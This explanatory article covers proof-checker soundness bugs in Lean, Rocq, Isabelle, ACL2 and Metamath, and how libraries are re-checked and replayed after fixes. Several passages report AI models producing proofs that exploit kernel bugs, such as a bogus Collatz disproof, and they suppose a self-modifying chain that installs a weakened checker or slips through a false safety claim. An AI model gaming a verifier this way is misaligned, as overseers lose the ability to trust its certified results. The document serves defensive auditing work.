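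Even so, two independent checkers give less protection against a deliberate attack than one might expect from their error rates. If each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. That figure doesn't hold when an attacker designs a proof to fool both. Lean's old kernel ignored whatever stood in the phantom position, so an attacker could fill it with anything that would fool the other checker. Lean's developers give the same warning in the notes for 4.32.2, and advise anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well.

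A checker gives even less protection if its code is ported from the original. Another external checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its handling of inductive types was ported from the kernel's, so running both gave no extra protection against that bug.

It is unclear how the proof came to combine the two bugs. Kumar believes it was a coincidence that the nanoda bug had become public shortly before, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Breitner suggests that the timing is due to models becoming strong enough to find such bugs, and Hulin's discovery fits that explanation. De Moura expects more such cases, and Brossard quotes him as saying that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

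### Which versions were affected

Brossard sent his advisory to a public security mailing list on 2 August. He asked there for a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw, and the flaw became CVE-2026-72844 on 20 August. The version details in VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* agree with Lean's release notes. Brossard's do not:

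| | Brossard | Lean and VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Affected stable versions | All up to 4.31.0 | All before 4.32.2 |
| Affected pre-release versions | Nightly builds up to 27 July | 4.33.0-rc1 |
| First stable version with the fix | None by 2 August | 4.32.2, on 28 July |
| Latest stable version when Kumar published | 4.31.0 | 4.32.1 |

Brossard was wrong about the stable releases. He had tested 4.31.0 and apparently took it for the newest version. Someone who relied on his advisory might have trusted 4.32.1, which still had the bug, or installed an experimental nightly build when a fixed stable version was already available.

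A version number higher than 4.32.2 doesn't guarantee a fix either, since the release candidate 4.33.0-rc1 still has the flaw. VulnCheck's page lists everything up to that candidate as a separate affected range, which, read literally, includes 4.32.2. But the copy of the record in Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists 4.32.2 as unaffected and 4.33.0-rc1 as affected.

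The records give no starting date for the flaw and list every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected, so an auditor can't skip old proofs by assuming they predate the bug.

### The repairs that followed

The developers then looked for other weaknesses in the kernel. In the notes for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, Lean (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes from both July point releases. The notes classify five as fixes for soundness problems and one as a fix for a possible problem. Most of the rest make the kernel stricter without fixing any known hole.

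Two of the soundness bugs affected users of comparator. One was the phantom-parameter bug. The other was that the kernel did not always recognise when an expression for a universe level could refer to Prop, Lean's universe of statements. Version 4.32.2 is therefore not enough for a thorough re-check. It would reject Kumar's proof but could still accept one that used the universe bug. Version 4.33.0 still had another kernel flaw, which Lean fixed later, and nanoda also accepted a bogus proof that exploited it.

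The Arena's test preserves the exploit as a file of about 1,100 lines, which a correct checker must reject. On 25 August the results covered 19 programs. Fifteen rejected the file, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. Official version 4.28.0, which has the bug, accepted it, as did a program named parse-only, which presumably just reads the file. The remaining two, mini and nyaya, neither accepted nor rejected it. The official kernel finishes the test in 31 milliseconds and nanoda in 2.

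A checker passes if it rejects this particular exploit. A related test, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, covers a gap that the July fix does not close. Its definition also hides something in a nested type. The hidden argument has a correct type, but it is a fixed value where the type's own parameter should be. Checking types can't detect this, so the kernel also has to compare the argument with the expected parameter. Nobody is known to have derived False from that definition.

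Lean's developers also promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels and checkers. Brossard had complained that the project had no published security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting on GitHub. Private reporting could have done little to keep this exploit secret, because Kumar's repository had been public for three days before anyone identified the bug.

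### Were old proofs checked again?

Brossard advises organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to re-check their existing proofs with a repaired kernel at the strictest setting. The repaired kernel is the important part, because the old one accepted his own proof of 0 = 1 at the same setting. He is especially concerned about certification schemes such as Common Criteria, whose highest level requires mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. He argues that any such proof produced with Lean would be in doubt until someone re-checked it.

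Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics in Lean, is the obvious place to look for other uses of the bug. There appears to be no public record that anyone searched it, or other public Lean packages, for definitions that relied on the bug.

There are still good reasons to think Mathlib's theorems are unaffected. An accidental exploit would require a metaprogram that bypassed the frontend and happened to put an ill-typed expression in a phantom position. Even then, the mistake would probably be harmless, because turning such an expression into a proof of False takes further deliberate work. Projects also have to rebuild their files when they move to a new version of Lean, and the new kernel then rechecks every definition. A library that builds with a repaired version is very unlikely to still contain an accidental use of this flaw.

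A rebuild is weaker evidence against a deliberate attack, because any malicious metaprogram in the project runs again in the same process as the kernel. To check for such an attack, one needs to export the proofs and check them separately with current versions of both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Packages that nobody has moved to a newer version haven't even had the routine rebuild.

Repairing this flaw was fairly easy because the false theorem never changed the kernel that had accepted it. The developers could correct the kernel's source code, and anyone with Kumar's files could then confirm that the new version rejected them. In a chain of self-modifications, correcting the original bug would not have removed a weakened checker that the bug had already allowed to be installed.

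## How other formal libraries were re-checked after kernel fixes

After a checker is repaired, the theorems it has already accepted stay in their libraries, and somebody has to decide which ones to check again. Lean's users faced that decision in July 2026. Users of Rocq, Isabelle, ACL2 and Metamath have faced it for much longer, and they handle it differently, mainly because their libraries store different things.

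### Rocq's list of critical bugs

Rocq's developers publish a list of known serious bugs going back to version 8.0. The edition that Debian distributes with version 8.20 has 56 entries, including six flaws that were still unfixed and one old bug that was probably never exploitable. An early edition, from when the project was still called Coq, carried the warning "work in progress with several open questions", and many fields in the later edition still contain only a question mark.

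A typical entry names the component at fault, the affected versions and the people who found the bug. Where the developers know, it also records whether the separate checker coqchk has the same flaw, and how likely a user is to run into it by accident. Somebody with a library of old proofs can use an entry like this:

1. Compare the version of Rocq that compiled the proofs with the affected range. If it falls outside, this flaw is irrelevant.
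2. See whether the proofs use the faulty component. One entry rates the risk as "none, unless using floating-point operations; high otherwise".
3. See whether coqchk shares the flaw. If it doesn't, running the coqchk that came with the old version is enough. If it does, the proofs have to go through a repaired version.
4. Use the risk rating to decide how urgent this is. Most ratings estimate the chance of an accident, so they are little help if the author of the proofs might have been dishonest.

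The answers vary a good deal from one flaw to the next:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Does coqchk share it? | Rated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native computation compares the wrong parts of two function types | 8.5 to 8.16.0 | No | Systematic |
| Wrong multiplication of large numbers on 32-bit machines | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | No, according to the list | Critical |
| Universe constraints missing from compiled files | 8.2 to 8.4 | No | Possible by mistake |
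| Universe constraints missing under template polymorphism | At least 8.4 to 8.9.1 | Yes | Moderate |
| Kernel accepts wrong information about which names mean the same thing | All, unfixed | Yes | Low |

At least 22 of the 56 entries concern the parts of the kernel that evaluate expressions. The kernel often has to do this to decide whether two expressions are equal, and it can use a plain interpreter, a faster virtual machine or native machine code. Coqchk has only the interpreter, so bugs in the other two cannot affect it, but it may take far longer than the kernel to check a proof that relies on a long calculation.

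The multiplication bug shows why the fields need careful reading. It affected only 32-bit machines, where every calculation with the affected library of large numbers was wrong. The entry lists coqchk as unaffected because it has no virtual machine. But the same entry lists all three ways of computing as sources of the bug, including the interpreter, which coqchk does have. A later entry about arrays also lists all three and marks coqchk as affected. It is therefore safer to assume that coqchk may have had the multiplication bug too.

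The low ratings for accidental exploits are reasonable for proofs that people write by hand, but they don't carry over to automated proof search. For a kernel bug to do harm when someone verifies a compiler by hand, they would have to stumble on it while trying to prove a wrong optimisation correct, reviewers would have to overlook the strange proof, and the optimisation would have to fail so rarely that tests missed it too.

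### The constraints that went missing from compiled files

Enrico Tassi found one of these bugs by running coqchk on Mathematical Components, a large library of formal mathematics. The bug concerned the constraints on the order of Rocq's universes.

The kernel generates some constraints when it checks a module against its interface. It enforced these during the session but did not write them to the compiled file. A second file could then load the first without those constraints and require the opposite order, and the kernel would not detect the conflict. An exploit therefore needed several files, each of which looked fine when compiled. The developers thought a user could create such a conflict by mistake.

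In this case the kernel checked each file correctly but then saved an incomplete record. Watching the kernel accept the files would not have revealed the error, but coqchk works from the compiled files. The developers fixed the three affected releases and the development version in March 2014. The entry mentions no theorem in Mathematical Components that turned out to be false.

### Template polymorphism, 2006 to 2019

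Tassi's bug was one coqchk could expose, but coqchk shared the template polymorphism flaw, which lasted thirteen years. Template polymorphism lets people define a type such as lists once and use it at several universe levels. Hugo Herbelin added it on 23 May 2006. The kernel did not collect all the constraints on the level of a type's parameter, so it could accept a definition that breaks the required order of levels.

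The repair came in stages:

- In 2011, Herbelin fixed a special case that Bruno Barras had found, in which two parameters shared a level.
- In August 2019, Maxime Dénès and Matthieu Sozeau fixed a more general form, after Gaëtan Gilbert had found another way to make levels coincide.
- In November 2019, Gilbert fixed a further variant that the August repair had missed. In this one, a parameter and the arguments of a constructor used the same level.

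According to the list, a fourth flaw, in the rules for what can be deduced from an inductive type, also came from the May 2006 change. That one accepted modification therefore accounts for four entries, and the last repair came more than thirteen years later.

The 2011 repair left the general flaw in the kernel, though it must have looked complete at the time. Anyone who re-checked a library only after that repair would still have been relying on a flawed kernel. Old copies of coqchk would not have caught the problem either, because the developers tried the exploit on versions 8.4 and 8.9 and both accepted it. For versions 8.1 to 8.3 they had no working exploit but thought one was possible in principle. Proofs from this whole period could be adequately re-checked only by recompiling them with a version that contained the November fix.

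### Recursion and the Sets library

Rocq also has to restrict recursion, the practice of defining a function in terms of itself. Tan and Forster (2025), in *Towards Formalising the Guard Checker of Rocq*, show why with a one-line example. Their function "boom" takes a number *n*, is declared to return a proof of False, and only calls itself on *n* again. It never returns anything, but without the restriction, "boom 0" would count as a proof of False because it has the right type.

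Rocq's defence is the guard condition, which allows a recursive function to call itself only on something smaller than its argument, such as a part of it. The guard checker enforces this condition. It has to detect when one thing is part of another, and people want it to do so even in fairly complicated code.

The guard condition turned out to contradict Sets, a library that Rocq's developers had distributed since version 6.1 in the 1990s. The library assumes propositional extensionality, the axiom that two statements are equal whenever each implies the other. Mathematicians generally regard this as harmless. With the old guard condition, however, it led to a proof of False:

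1. Define a type T with one constructor, which takes a function from False to T. False has no members, so such a function exists trivially, and T therefore has a member.
2. "False implies T" is also a true statement. Two true statements imply each other, so by the axiom this statement is equal to T.
3. Define a recursive function that takes a member of T and promises a proof of False. It unpacks its argument, finds the function *f* inside, uses the equality from step 2 to turn *f* into a member of T, and calls itself on the result.
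4. The guard checker sees that *f* is part of the argument and continues to treat it as smaller after the conversion. It accepts the recursive function, which never finishes. Applied to the member of T from step 1, this function is a proof of False.

According to Debian's copy of the list, the library was inconsistent from the beginning, although nobody knew, but this was "not a bug per se", since the axiom and the guard condition were each defensible and failed only in combination. Daniel Schepler, Dénès and Arthur Azevedo de Amorim found the conflict, and Barras and Dénès changed the guard condition in October 2014.

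They could have dropped the axiom instead. That would have affected only people who used it, whereas a stricter guard condition applies to every recursive function, including those in projects that had never loaded the Sets library. Some of those functions would then need rewriting even though nothing was wrong with them. But many users wanted to assume the axiom, and keeping the old guard condition would have left them all at risk of inconsistency.

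#### The conflict came back

In September 2025 the developers released version 9.1, and Rocq's change log for it includes another repair of a guard checker that made propositional extensionality inconsistent. The regression test, a small file that the developers keep so that they notice if the problem returns, uses natural numbers. Debian's *bug_21053.v* reproduces it. The test supposes that someone has an equality between the type of natural numbers and itself which, when used for rewriting, turns 0 into 1. It then defines a function *f* as follows, where *n*\* stands for *n* after such rewriting:

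f(0) = 0, and f(n + 1) = f(n\*) + 1

For *n* = 0, the rewritten value *n*\* is 1, so the second equation becomes f(1) = f(1) + 1, which no number satisfies. A correct guard checker must not treat *n*\* as part of *n*. The test checks that Rocq now rejects the definition.

A third flaw of this family appeared in 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), the guard checker in versions up to 9.2.0 does not re-check the recursive structure of a type's parameter after a rewrite has changed it. All three flaws involve recursion on something the user has rewritten along an equality between types. Anyone who re-checked a library after the 2014 or 2025 repair had good reason to trust it more, but had to be able to re-check it again later.

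### A proof that had used a hole

The list records versions and components but not the libraries that a flaw affected, so finding out what broke requires looking at the libraries themselves. A clear example is MetaRocq, a project that describes Rocq's own logic inside Rocq and proves theorems about it. The release notes for MetaRocq *v1.4-9.0.1* include "a few fixes due to corrections in the guard checker", and one of the changes is titled "Fix the proof using a hole in the guard checker".

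A proof in MetaRocq, a project meant to put Rocq's correctness on a firmer footing, accidentally exploited this soundness bug. The kernel had accepted an invalid argument, but a valid one for the same result was available. As far as the notes show, the contributors repaired the proof and kept the theorem. It is plausible that this would happen in MetaRocq, because reasoning about a proof language takes complicated recursion that ordinary mathematics seldom needs.

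Rocq 9.1 contained several fixes to the guard checker, so it isn't certain which flaw the proof had used. Of the six kernel fixes in the change log for 9.1.0, five explicitly concern an inconsistency. In one, the checker did not look for forbidden recursive calls in some of a function's arguments. In another, it did not fully check nested case distinctions. The developers put these guard fixes at the top of their summary.

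### The bugs found with an AI model in 2026

In early 2026 Tristan Stérin found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Public advisories credit him and Brossard with finding two bugs in the guard checker. Brossard also wrote the advisory on the Lean flaw.

VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a flaw in how the guard checker handled recursive functions that call each other. The checker has to determine which of their parameters are uniform, meaning that they keep the same value in every call, but it examined only the calls that a function makes to itself. If neither function called itself directly, the checker had no calls to examine and treated every parameter as uniform. It therefore failed to detect a parameter that grew each time one function called the other.

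VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes the other flaw, in which a user passes a recursive function to a second recursive function that applies it to something that isn't smaller. If the second function is an ordinary definition instead, the guard checker expands it, finds the bad call and rejects it, but the checker didn't do the same for a recursive one.

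The first flaw dates from version 8.20, so it does not affect proofs compiled only with 8.19. The second affects every version before 9.2.0. Coqchk is unlikely to help with either, because it uses the kernel's own code to check recursion.

Users could easily have missed the repair. Rocq's (2026) announcement of version 9.2.0 on 30 March listed thirteen main changes, none of them a soundness fix. The full change log has a line about "uniform arguments of nested fixpoints" that refers to three reported issues but, unlike the entries for 9.1, does not mention an inconsistency. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72705 rocq* (2026), a tracker entry that seems to concern the second flaw, dates from 24 August. For almost five months, people who upgraded were probably re-checking their libraries against these flaws without knowing they had a reason to.

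### Why an upgrade re-checks a library

A Rocq user normally writes a proof as a script of tactics such as "use induction" or "simplify". Running the script produces a proof term, which is a complete expression that the kernel checks and Rocq stores in a compiled file. A new version of Rocq can't read the compiled files of an old one, so anyone who upgrades has to run all the scripts again, and the new kernel checks every resulting term.

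Most libraries are re-checked when they are rebuilt for a new release of the proof assistant. Fedora closed its record of CVE-2026-72705 in October 2026 by shipping Rocq 9.3.0, and a distribution that changes its version of Rocq must also rebuild the Rocq libraries it packages. The rebuild re-checks those libraries even if nobody organises an audit or knows about the flaw. As with Lean, a project that nobody upgrades is not re-checked.

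If coqchk shares a flaw with the kernel, the old version can't detect the problem in old compiled files, and the fixed version can't read their file format. The user has to re-run the proof scripts, which may fail for reasons unrelated to soundness.

Rocq's change log gives many such reasons. In 9.2, tactics expand definitions less than before, which can affect the next tactic. Some automatically generated hypotheses have new names, so a script that uses an old name may fail. Another change affects which part of a formula a rewriting command selects, and the developers left an option to restore the old behaviour while people repair their scripts. MetaRocq renamed its modules in the same release that repaired the bad proof, so any project that used MetaRocq would have failed to compile until somebody updated the names, even if none of its proofs were doubtful.

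A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence that a proof relied on the flaw. Where it fails is more informative. If a tactic stops with an error, no finished proof has reached the kernel yet, so the new kernel rule can't be the cause. If the script runs to the end and the guard checker then rejects the result, the repair is the likely cause, although the theorem may still be true.

A cleaner test is to change the kernel and leave the tactics alone. Rocq's developers have sometimes made this possible by backporting a repair, which means adding it to older versions. In April 2014 Dénès fixed a guard bug in the development version and in versions 8.1 to 8.4, and a backport to 8.0 followed in 2015. A user who compiles an old library with the repaired edition of the same version sees only the effect of the repair.

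Even coqchk can fail on a proof for reasons other than a logical error. A patch to std++, a Rocq library from the Iris project hosted by MPI-SWS, changes a proof about writing numbers as decimal digits. The author added a step with the comment "this makes coqchk happy" and noted that coqchk still failed on a related lemma. The new step leaves the first lemma's statement unchanged and controls when the proof expands a definition, which suggests that coqchk had trouble with the computation and hadn't found a logical error.

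### Isabelle: a circle through a type

Isabelle is another widely used proof assistant, and its main logic is called Isabelle/HOL. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, in which they showed that users could prove False with nothing more than definitions. Their example, in essence, goes like this:

1. Declare a constant *c* that is either true or false, but leave its definition for later.
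2. Define a type T whose members are the values "true" and *c*. If *c* is true, these are the same value and T has one member. If *c* is false, T has two.
3. Now define *c* as the statement "T has two different members".

If *c* is true, T has only one member, which makes *c* false. If *c* is false, T has two members, which makes *c* true. Isabelle already rejected circular definitions, but it followed dependencies only from constant to constant, so it missed this one, which passes through a type. Kunčar and Popescu proved that Isabelle/HOL is consistent if it also tracks dependencies through types, which it has done since Isabelle2016.

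People are unlikely to write such a circular definition by accident, because it requires an odd type definition that depends on a constant not yet defined. Routine maintenance of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection of Isabelle developments, also provided a way to look for others. The Archive's editors keep its entries working with each new Isabelle release, which means rerunning every script because Isabelle does not normally store complete proof terms. These reruns applied the stricter check to the Archive, along with the release's other changes.

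A flaw that became known in 2025 was in a different part of the system, normalisation by evaluation. This is a fast method of computing with Isabelle's functions, and the kernel accepts its results without checking them. Isabelle calls such a trusted component an oracle. It attaches the oracle's name to every theorem that relies on the oracle, directly or through other theorems, and the thm_oracles command shows these names. An auditor can therefore find the theorems that relied on normalisation by evaluation and prove them again by slower means. Rocq's Print Assumptions offers nothing similar for a bug in the guard checker, because every recursive function depends on the guard checker and a list of affected theorems would include nearly everything.

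### ACL2: a new version cancels old certificates

ACL2 is a theorem prover often used to verify hardware, and Milawa's logic is modelled on its logic. ACL2's libraries consist of files called books. When ACL2 has proved everything in a book, it writes a certificate, which is a record that the proofs succeeded, with checksums to show whether the book has changed since. The certificate does not contain the proofs.

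An ACL2 book's certificate contains the version number of the ACL2 that wrote it, and a different version treats the book as uncertified. Users can still load the book, with a warning, but to recertify it they must have the new version prove everything again. ACL2's release notes regularly describe soundness bugs and their repairs. Because of this rule, a certificate from a faulty version doesn't silently carry over to a repaired one, and nobody has to judge whether a particular book used the faulty component.

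The rule also cancels certificates after upgrades that contain no soundness fix. Recertifying a book takes a lot of computation because ACL2 has to search for the proofs again, guided only by the hints in the book. If the search methods have changed, a proof can fail even though the theorem is true and the old proof was valid.

### Metamath: one library, many verifiers

Metamath avoids that problem by storing every step of every proof, so a verifier doesn't have to search for missing steps. It only checks that each step is a correct substitution into an axiom or an earlier theorem. This is simple enough that one well-known verifier is a few hundred lines of Python. People have written more than a dozen verifiers in different programming languages. Metamath's main library, set.mm, builds a large part of mathematics from the axioms of set theory, and its maintainers run several of these verifiers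 on proposed changes.

If one verifier is faulty, the others can check the same file unchanged, usually within seconds or minutes. A failure here is much easier to interpret than in Rocq, because no tactic could have changed in the meantime, so either the proof or one of the verifiers is wrong.

| System | What the library keeps | What a re-check after an upgrade runs | Can changes to proof search break a valid proof? |
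|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | Scripts, with proof terms in version-specific compiled files | The scripts, then the kernel | Yes |
| Isabelle | Scripts | The scripts, through the kernel | Yes |
| ACL2 | Books with hints | The search for each proof | Yes |
| Metamath | Every proof step | The stored steps | No |

Multiple verifiers still read the same file, so a flaw in its axioms can affect them all. Metamath treats definitions as a kind of axiom, and a basic verifier accepts whatever axioms the file contains. If someone added a contradictory definition, every verifier could correctly accept proofs that follow from it. The maintainers prevent this with an additional check on definitions. The Sets library had the same weakness, because no second implementation of Rocq's rules would have rejected an axiom that contradicted the guard condition.

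### How many library theorems turned out to be false?

Rocq's list of critical bugs doesn't track which theorems depended on each checker flaw, so it can't be used to count the affected theorems. No entry in that list, or kernel entry in the change logs for 9.1 and 9.2, names a library theorem that turned out to be false because of a kernel bug.

The list does record false axioms. From version 8.11.0 to 8.11.2, the floating-point library described the comparison of two numbers incorrectly, and a user could prove False from it. A separate mistake in the same library, in the code that classifies floating-point numbers, had a similar effect and lasted until 8.15.1. In both cases the developers corrected the library without changing the kernel. Only proofs that used those axioms needed review, and Print Assumptions could identify them.

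MetaRocq's case is less serious because, although the proof was invalid, its contributors were apparently able to prove the theorem properly. There may well be more cases like it. When maintainers move a project to a new version, they fix whatever fails, often dozens of scripts at once, and have little reason to record whether each failure came from the kernel or a renamed hypothesis. The MetaRocq case is easy to find only because the contributor named the cause in the title of the change.

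## Proof replay: what must be kept and what it can show

Most of the re-checks described so far were side effects of an upgrade. Replay is a re-check that somebody runs on purpose, putting the stored certificates, in order, through a checker that the suspect chain has had no chance to change. For a Lean proof, the full procedure has five steps:

1. Export the declarations (the definitions, theorems and axioms that the proof depends on) as complete terms, with no tactics left to run.
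2. Start a clean process with a repaired or independent checker, preferably on another machine.
3. Feed the declarations to the checker in order, so that each one can use only those it has already accepted.
4. Compare the final statement with a trusted copy.
5. List the axioms that the proof uses and compare them with a list of permitted ones.

Step 3 is the replay in the narrow sense, but a worthless proof can get past it even if the checker has no flaw.

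### Why the other steps are needed

*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes Lean multiply wherever the rest of the file adds two natural numbers. The second claims that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean builds the file, the replay tool accepts it, the list of axioms looks normal, and Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. Step 4 catches the trick because it uses a trusted copy of the statement, written without the first line, in which the plus sign still means addition. In a chain of self-modifications, someone could get a false safety claim accepted in the same way, for instance by redefining what counts as a lost record.

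In 2025, a proof by a model from the AI company DeepSeek used an ordinary tactic that triggered a bug that kept Lean from recording the theorem. Rute points out that the replay tool would not have revealed this, because it didn't check that the theorem was there.

Step 5 is necessary because an axiom needs no proof, so a checker will normally accept any well-formed one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a fake proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. It used native_decide, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. The logical definition of a low-level string function gave an empty string for a one-byte slice at an enormous position, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Together, these results prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the fake proof follows from that contradiction. The kernel was not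 at fault, and the list of axioms showed Lean's three usual ones and a fourth that native_decide had added.

As for step 2, opening a Lean file can run arbitrary code. In the discussion Rute started, Niels Voss pointed out that such code could alter the Lean installation so that it always accepts certain proofs. He concluded that in extreme cases people have to check the proof on a trusted machine, separate from the one that ran the tactics. This precaution is reasonable after an exploited flaw in a self-modifying system, because the suspect version may have controlled the machine it ran on.

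### What each tool adds

Leanchecker (formerly lean4checker) reads Lean's compiled files and passes their declarations to the kernel again. This exposes theorems that a metaprogram added without the kernel checking them, and mistakes in how Lean manages the kernel's state, for example when it processes proofs in parallel. It doesn't protect against bugs in the kernel itself. Lean's documentation also warns that the tool doesn't validate the format of the compiled files, so an attacker could craft a malformed one.

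Lean4export writes the declarations out as text so that a checker doesn't have to load Lean's compiled files, but anyone relying on the check must trust the exporter to write what those files contain. Nanoda reads this text and checks it with a separately written kernel. Its Lean 4 version already supported a basic list of permitted axioms when Chris Bailey announced it in January 2024, in a post preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive.

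Comparator takes a challenge file with the trusted statement and a solution file from an untrusted source. It builds the solution in a sandbox, exports it, compares the statements and axioms, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel. Its sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, permits the three usual axioms but leaves nanoda, a second kernel, switched off, so anyone who copies it gets only one kernel. A benchmark on Reservoir pins exact revisions of comparator, lean4export and the sandbox program, because the sandbox's numbered releases up to 0.1.15 lack fixes that comparator needs.

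Coqchk, Rocq's counterpart to leanchecker, is slightly more independent, because it leaves out the kernel's fast methods of computation.

### What to store

A library can keep its proofs in three forms, which age differently:

| Stored form | What a re-check needs | After the tools change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source scripts | Frontend, tactics, metaprograms and kernel | Somebody may have to repair the scripts | Untrusted code runs again |
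| Compiled files | The version of Lean that wrote them | The new version can't load them | A malformed file may attack the program that loads it |
| Exported proof terms | Any checker that reads the format | Usable while checkers still support the format | The exporter may have omitted or changed something |

Compiled files are the worst choice for long-term storage. Lean rejects a compiled file from a different version because its header is incompatible, and lean4export must come from the same version of Lean as the files it reads, as users found in the thread *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025). An archive of compiled files is therefore of little use without the old tools. The files may also be incomplete. According to the notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026), a full disk could previously leave a truncated file without an error message.

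Exported terms last longer. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* gives results for an experimental variant of nanoda. The same copy of this program accepted one library exported from Lean 4.26.0, another from a pre-release of 4.27.0, and Mathlib from 4.29.0. But old formats can cause misleading rejections. One test file holds a proof of False, and sonanoda rejected it only because the file's header lacked a field that the program expected. The Arena counted this as a correct rejection, although sonanoda never examined the proof. If an old certificate from a chain failed in this way, the rejection would not show whether the certificate justified its change, so an auditor has to read the reason for each rejection.

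Exports also contain information that a checker should work out for itself. For every inductive type, Lean generates a recursor, a function from which it builds recursive definitions on that type. The export lists the recursor's rules, and a checker should rederive them and compare the results with the listed rules. The Lean Kernel Arena has a test file in which a false rule for the natural numbers leads to a proof of False. A checker that mistakenly compares the imported rules with themselves will accept the file, as nanoda did until a later repair. The Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch to rederive some of this information.

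The best archive for a chain of self-modifications would hold the exported terms for checking and the source for redoing steps whose certificates fail. It would also need a copy of each checker, since a certificate may use proof steps that only the checker of that time supported.

### What a full replay costs

Mathlib is the largest valid test in the Lean Kernel Arena. Its export is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long, according to the Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The table below shows results from late November 2026 for seven of the 36 programs listed. The last column shows how many of the 97 invalid proofs each program accepted.

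| Checker | Language | Time for Mathlib | Memory | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB | 0 |
| rpylean | Python | 96 seconds | 4.4 GB | 4 |
| con-agua | x86-64 assembly | 10.9 minutes | 11.7 GB | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB | 0 |
| Official kernel 4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB | 0 |
| kiota | Rust | 36.8 minutes | 6.3 GB | 0 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB | 0 |

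Lean Kernel Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions executed, at a fixed rate of six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. Actual times can be shorter because some checkers use several processor cores. In the earlier results for sonanoda, a check of Mathlib that counted as 16.9 minutes actually took 6.3 minutes.

Running nanoda after the official kernel increases computing time by less than half. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Bailey attributes nanoda's speed mainly to its having only one job, which lets it use simpler data structures and memory management. Speed on Mathlib is not evidence of soundness, because almost all of Mathlib's proofs are presumably valid and a program that accepted everything would do very well on this test. Rpylean is more than twenty times as fast as the official kernel but accepts four proofs that it should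 reject.

Bailey thinks full replay is suitable for a paper or a high-profile result, but too slow for the training loop of an AI model. It would also be too slow for a chain that modifies itself every few seconds. Such a chain could replay only each new step, and run a full replay at scheduled audits or when a flaw is discovered.

### The flaws fixed in Lean 4.34.0

Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September 2026, fixed three flaws that each allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three using the company's internal models. Exploiting them requires deliberately constructed input, so an ordinary development is unlikely to contain an exploit, but an untrusted certificate could.

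#### A cache that depended on the order of questions

The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal, and it caches its positive answers. The old cache grouped expressions. If the kernel had found *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, all three were in one group, and the cache treated *a* and *c* as equal.

That was unsafe because the kernel's equality test is incomplete and can fail to recognise a true equality. Without the cache, the kernel might accept the first two equalities and reject the third. Whether it accepted *a* = *c* therefore depended on what it had compared earlier. An attacker could exploit this to make the kernel build a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, and derive False from the mismatch. The repaired cache stores answers only for pairs the kernel has actually compared.

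An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits, and both nanoda and a newer checker, lean-inductive-models, rejected them. Replaying a proof in a clean process doesn't help if the certificate itself triggers the flaw. Another copy of the old kernel would presumably have made the same comparisons in the same order and accepted both exploits again.

#### A missing check that nanoda shared

Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel has to stop people from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could extract "true" from one proof and "false" from another proof of the same proposition, and conclude that true equals false because the proofs are equal.

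The kernel applied this restriction only when it identified a proposition. When it could not simplify an expression far enough to tell whether it was one, it should have rejected the expression, but it treated it as a non-proposition and skipped the restriction. Nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False. The developers found a second copy of the faulty check elsewhere in Lean's kernel and had to repair it separately.

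They believe that lean4lean did not have this flaw, which is surprising because Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes that program as derived directly from Lean's C++ kernel. Nanoda is the more independent of the two, yet it had the same flaw. Perhaps nanoda's author and the kernel's authors each made the easy mistake of taking "not recognised as a proposition" to mean "not a proposition".

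#### An overflowing counter

Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory while a Lean program runs, counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, and an attacker could create enough references to make it wrap around and corrupt the object's state. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and the attacker could use that to prove False.

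Kernels built on another runtime were unaffected, so replaying the proof with nanoda would have helped. Lean4lean runs on Lean's runtime, so it was probably exposed even if its own logic was sound. The exploit might have failed on a machine with less free memory, so two people could have run the same kernel on the same certificate and got different results.

The table adds the July flaw, through which Kumar's disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed:

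| Flaw in Lean's kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameter | Not affected | Affected |
| Order-dependent cache | Rejected both exploits | Unknown |
| Missing check for propositions | Affected | Probably not affected |
| Reference-count overflow | Not affected | Probably affected |

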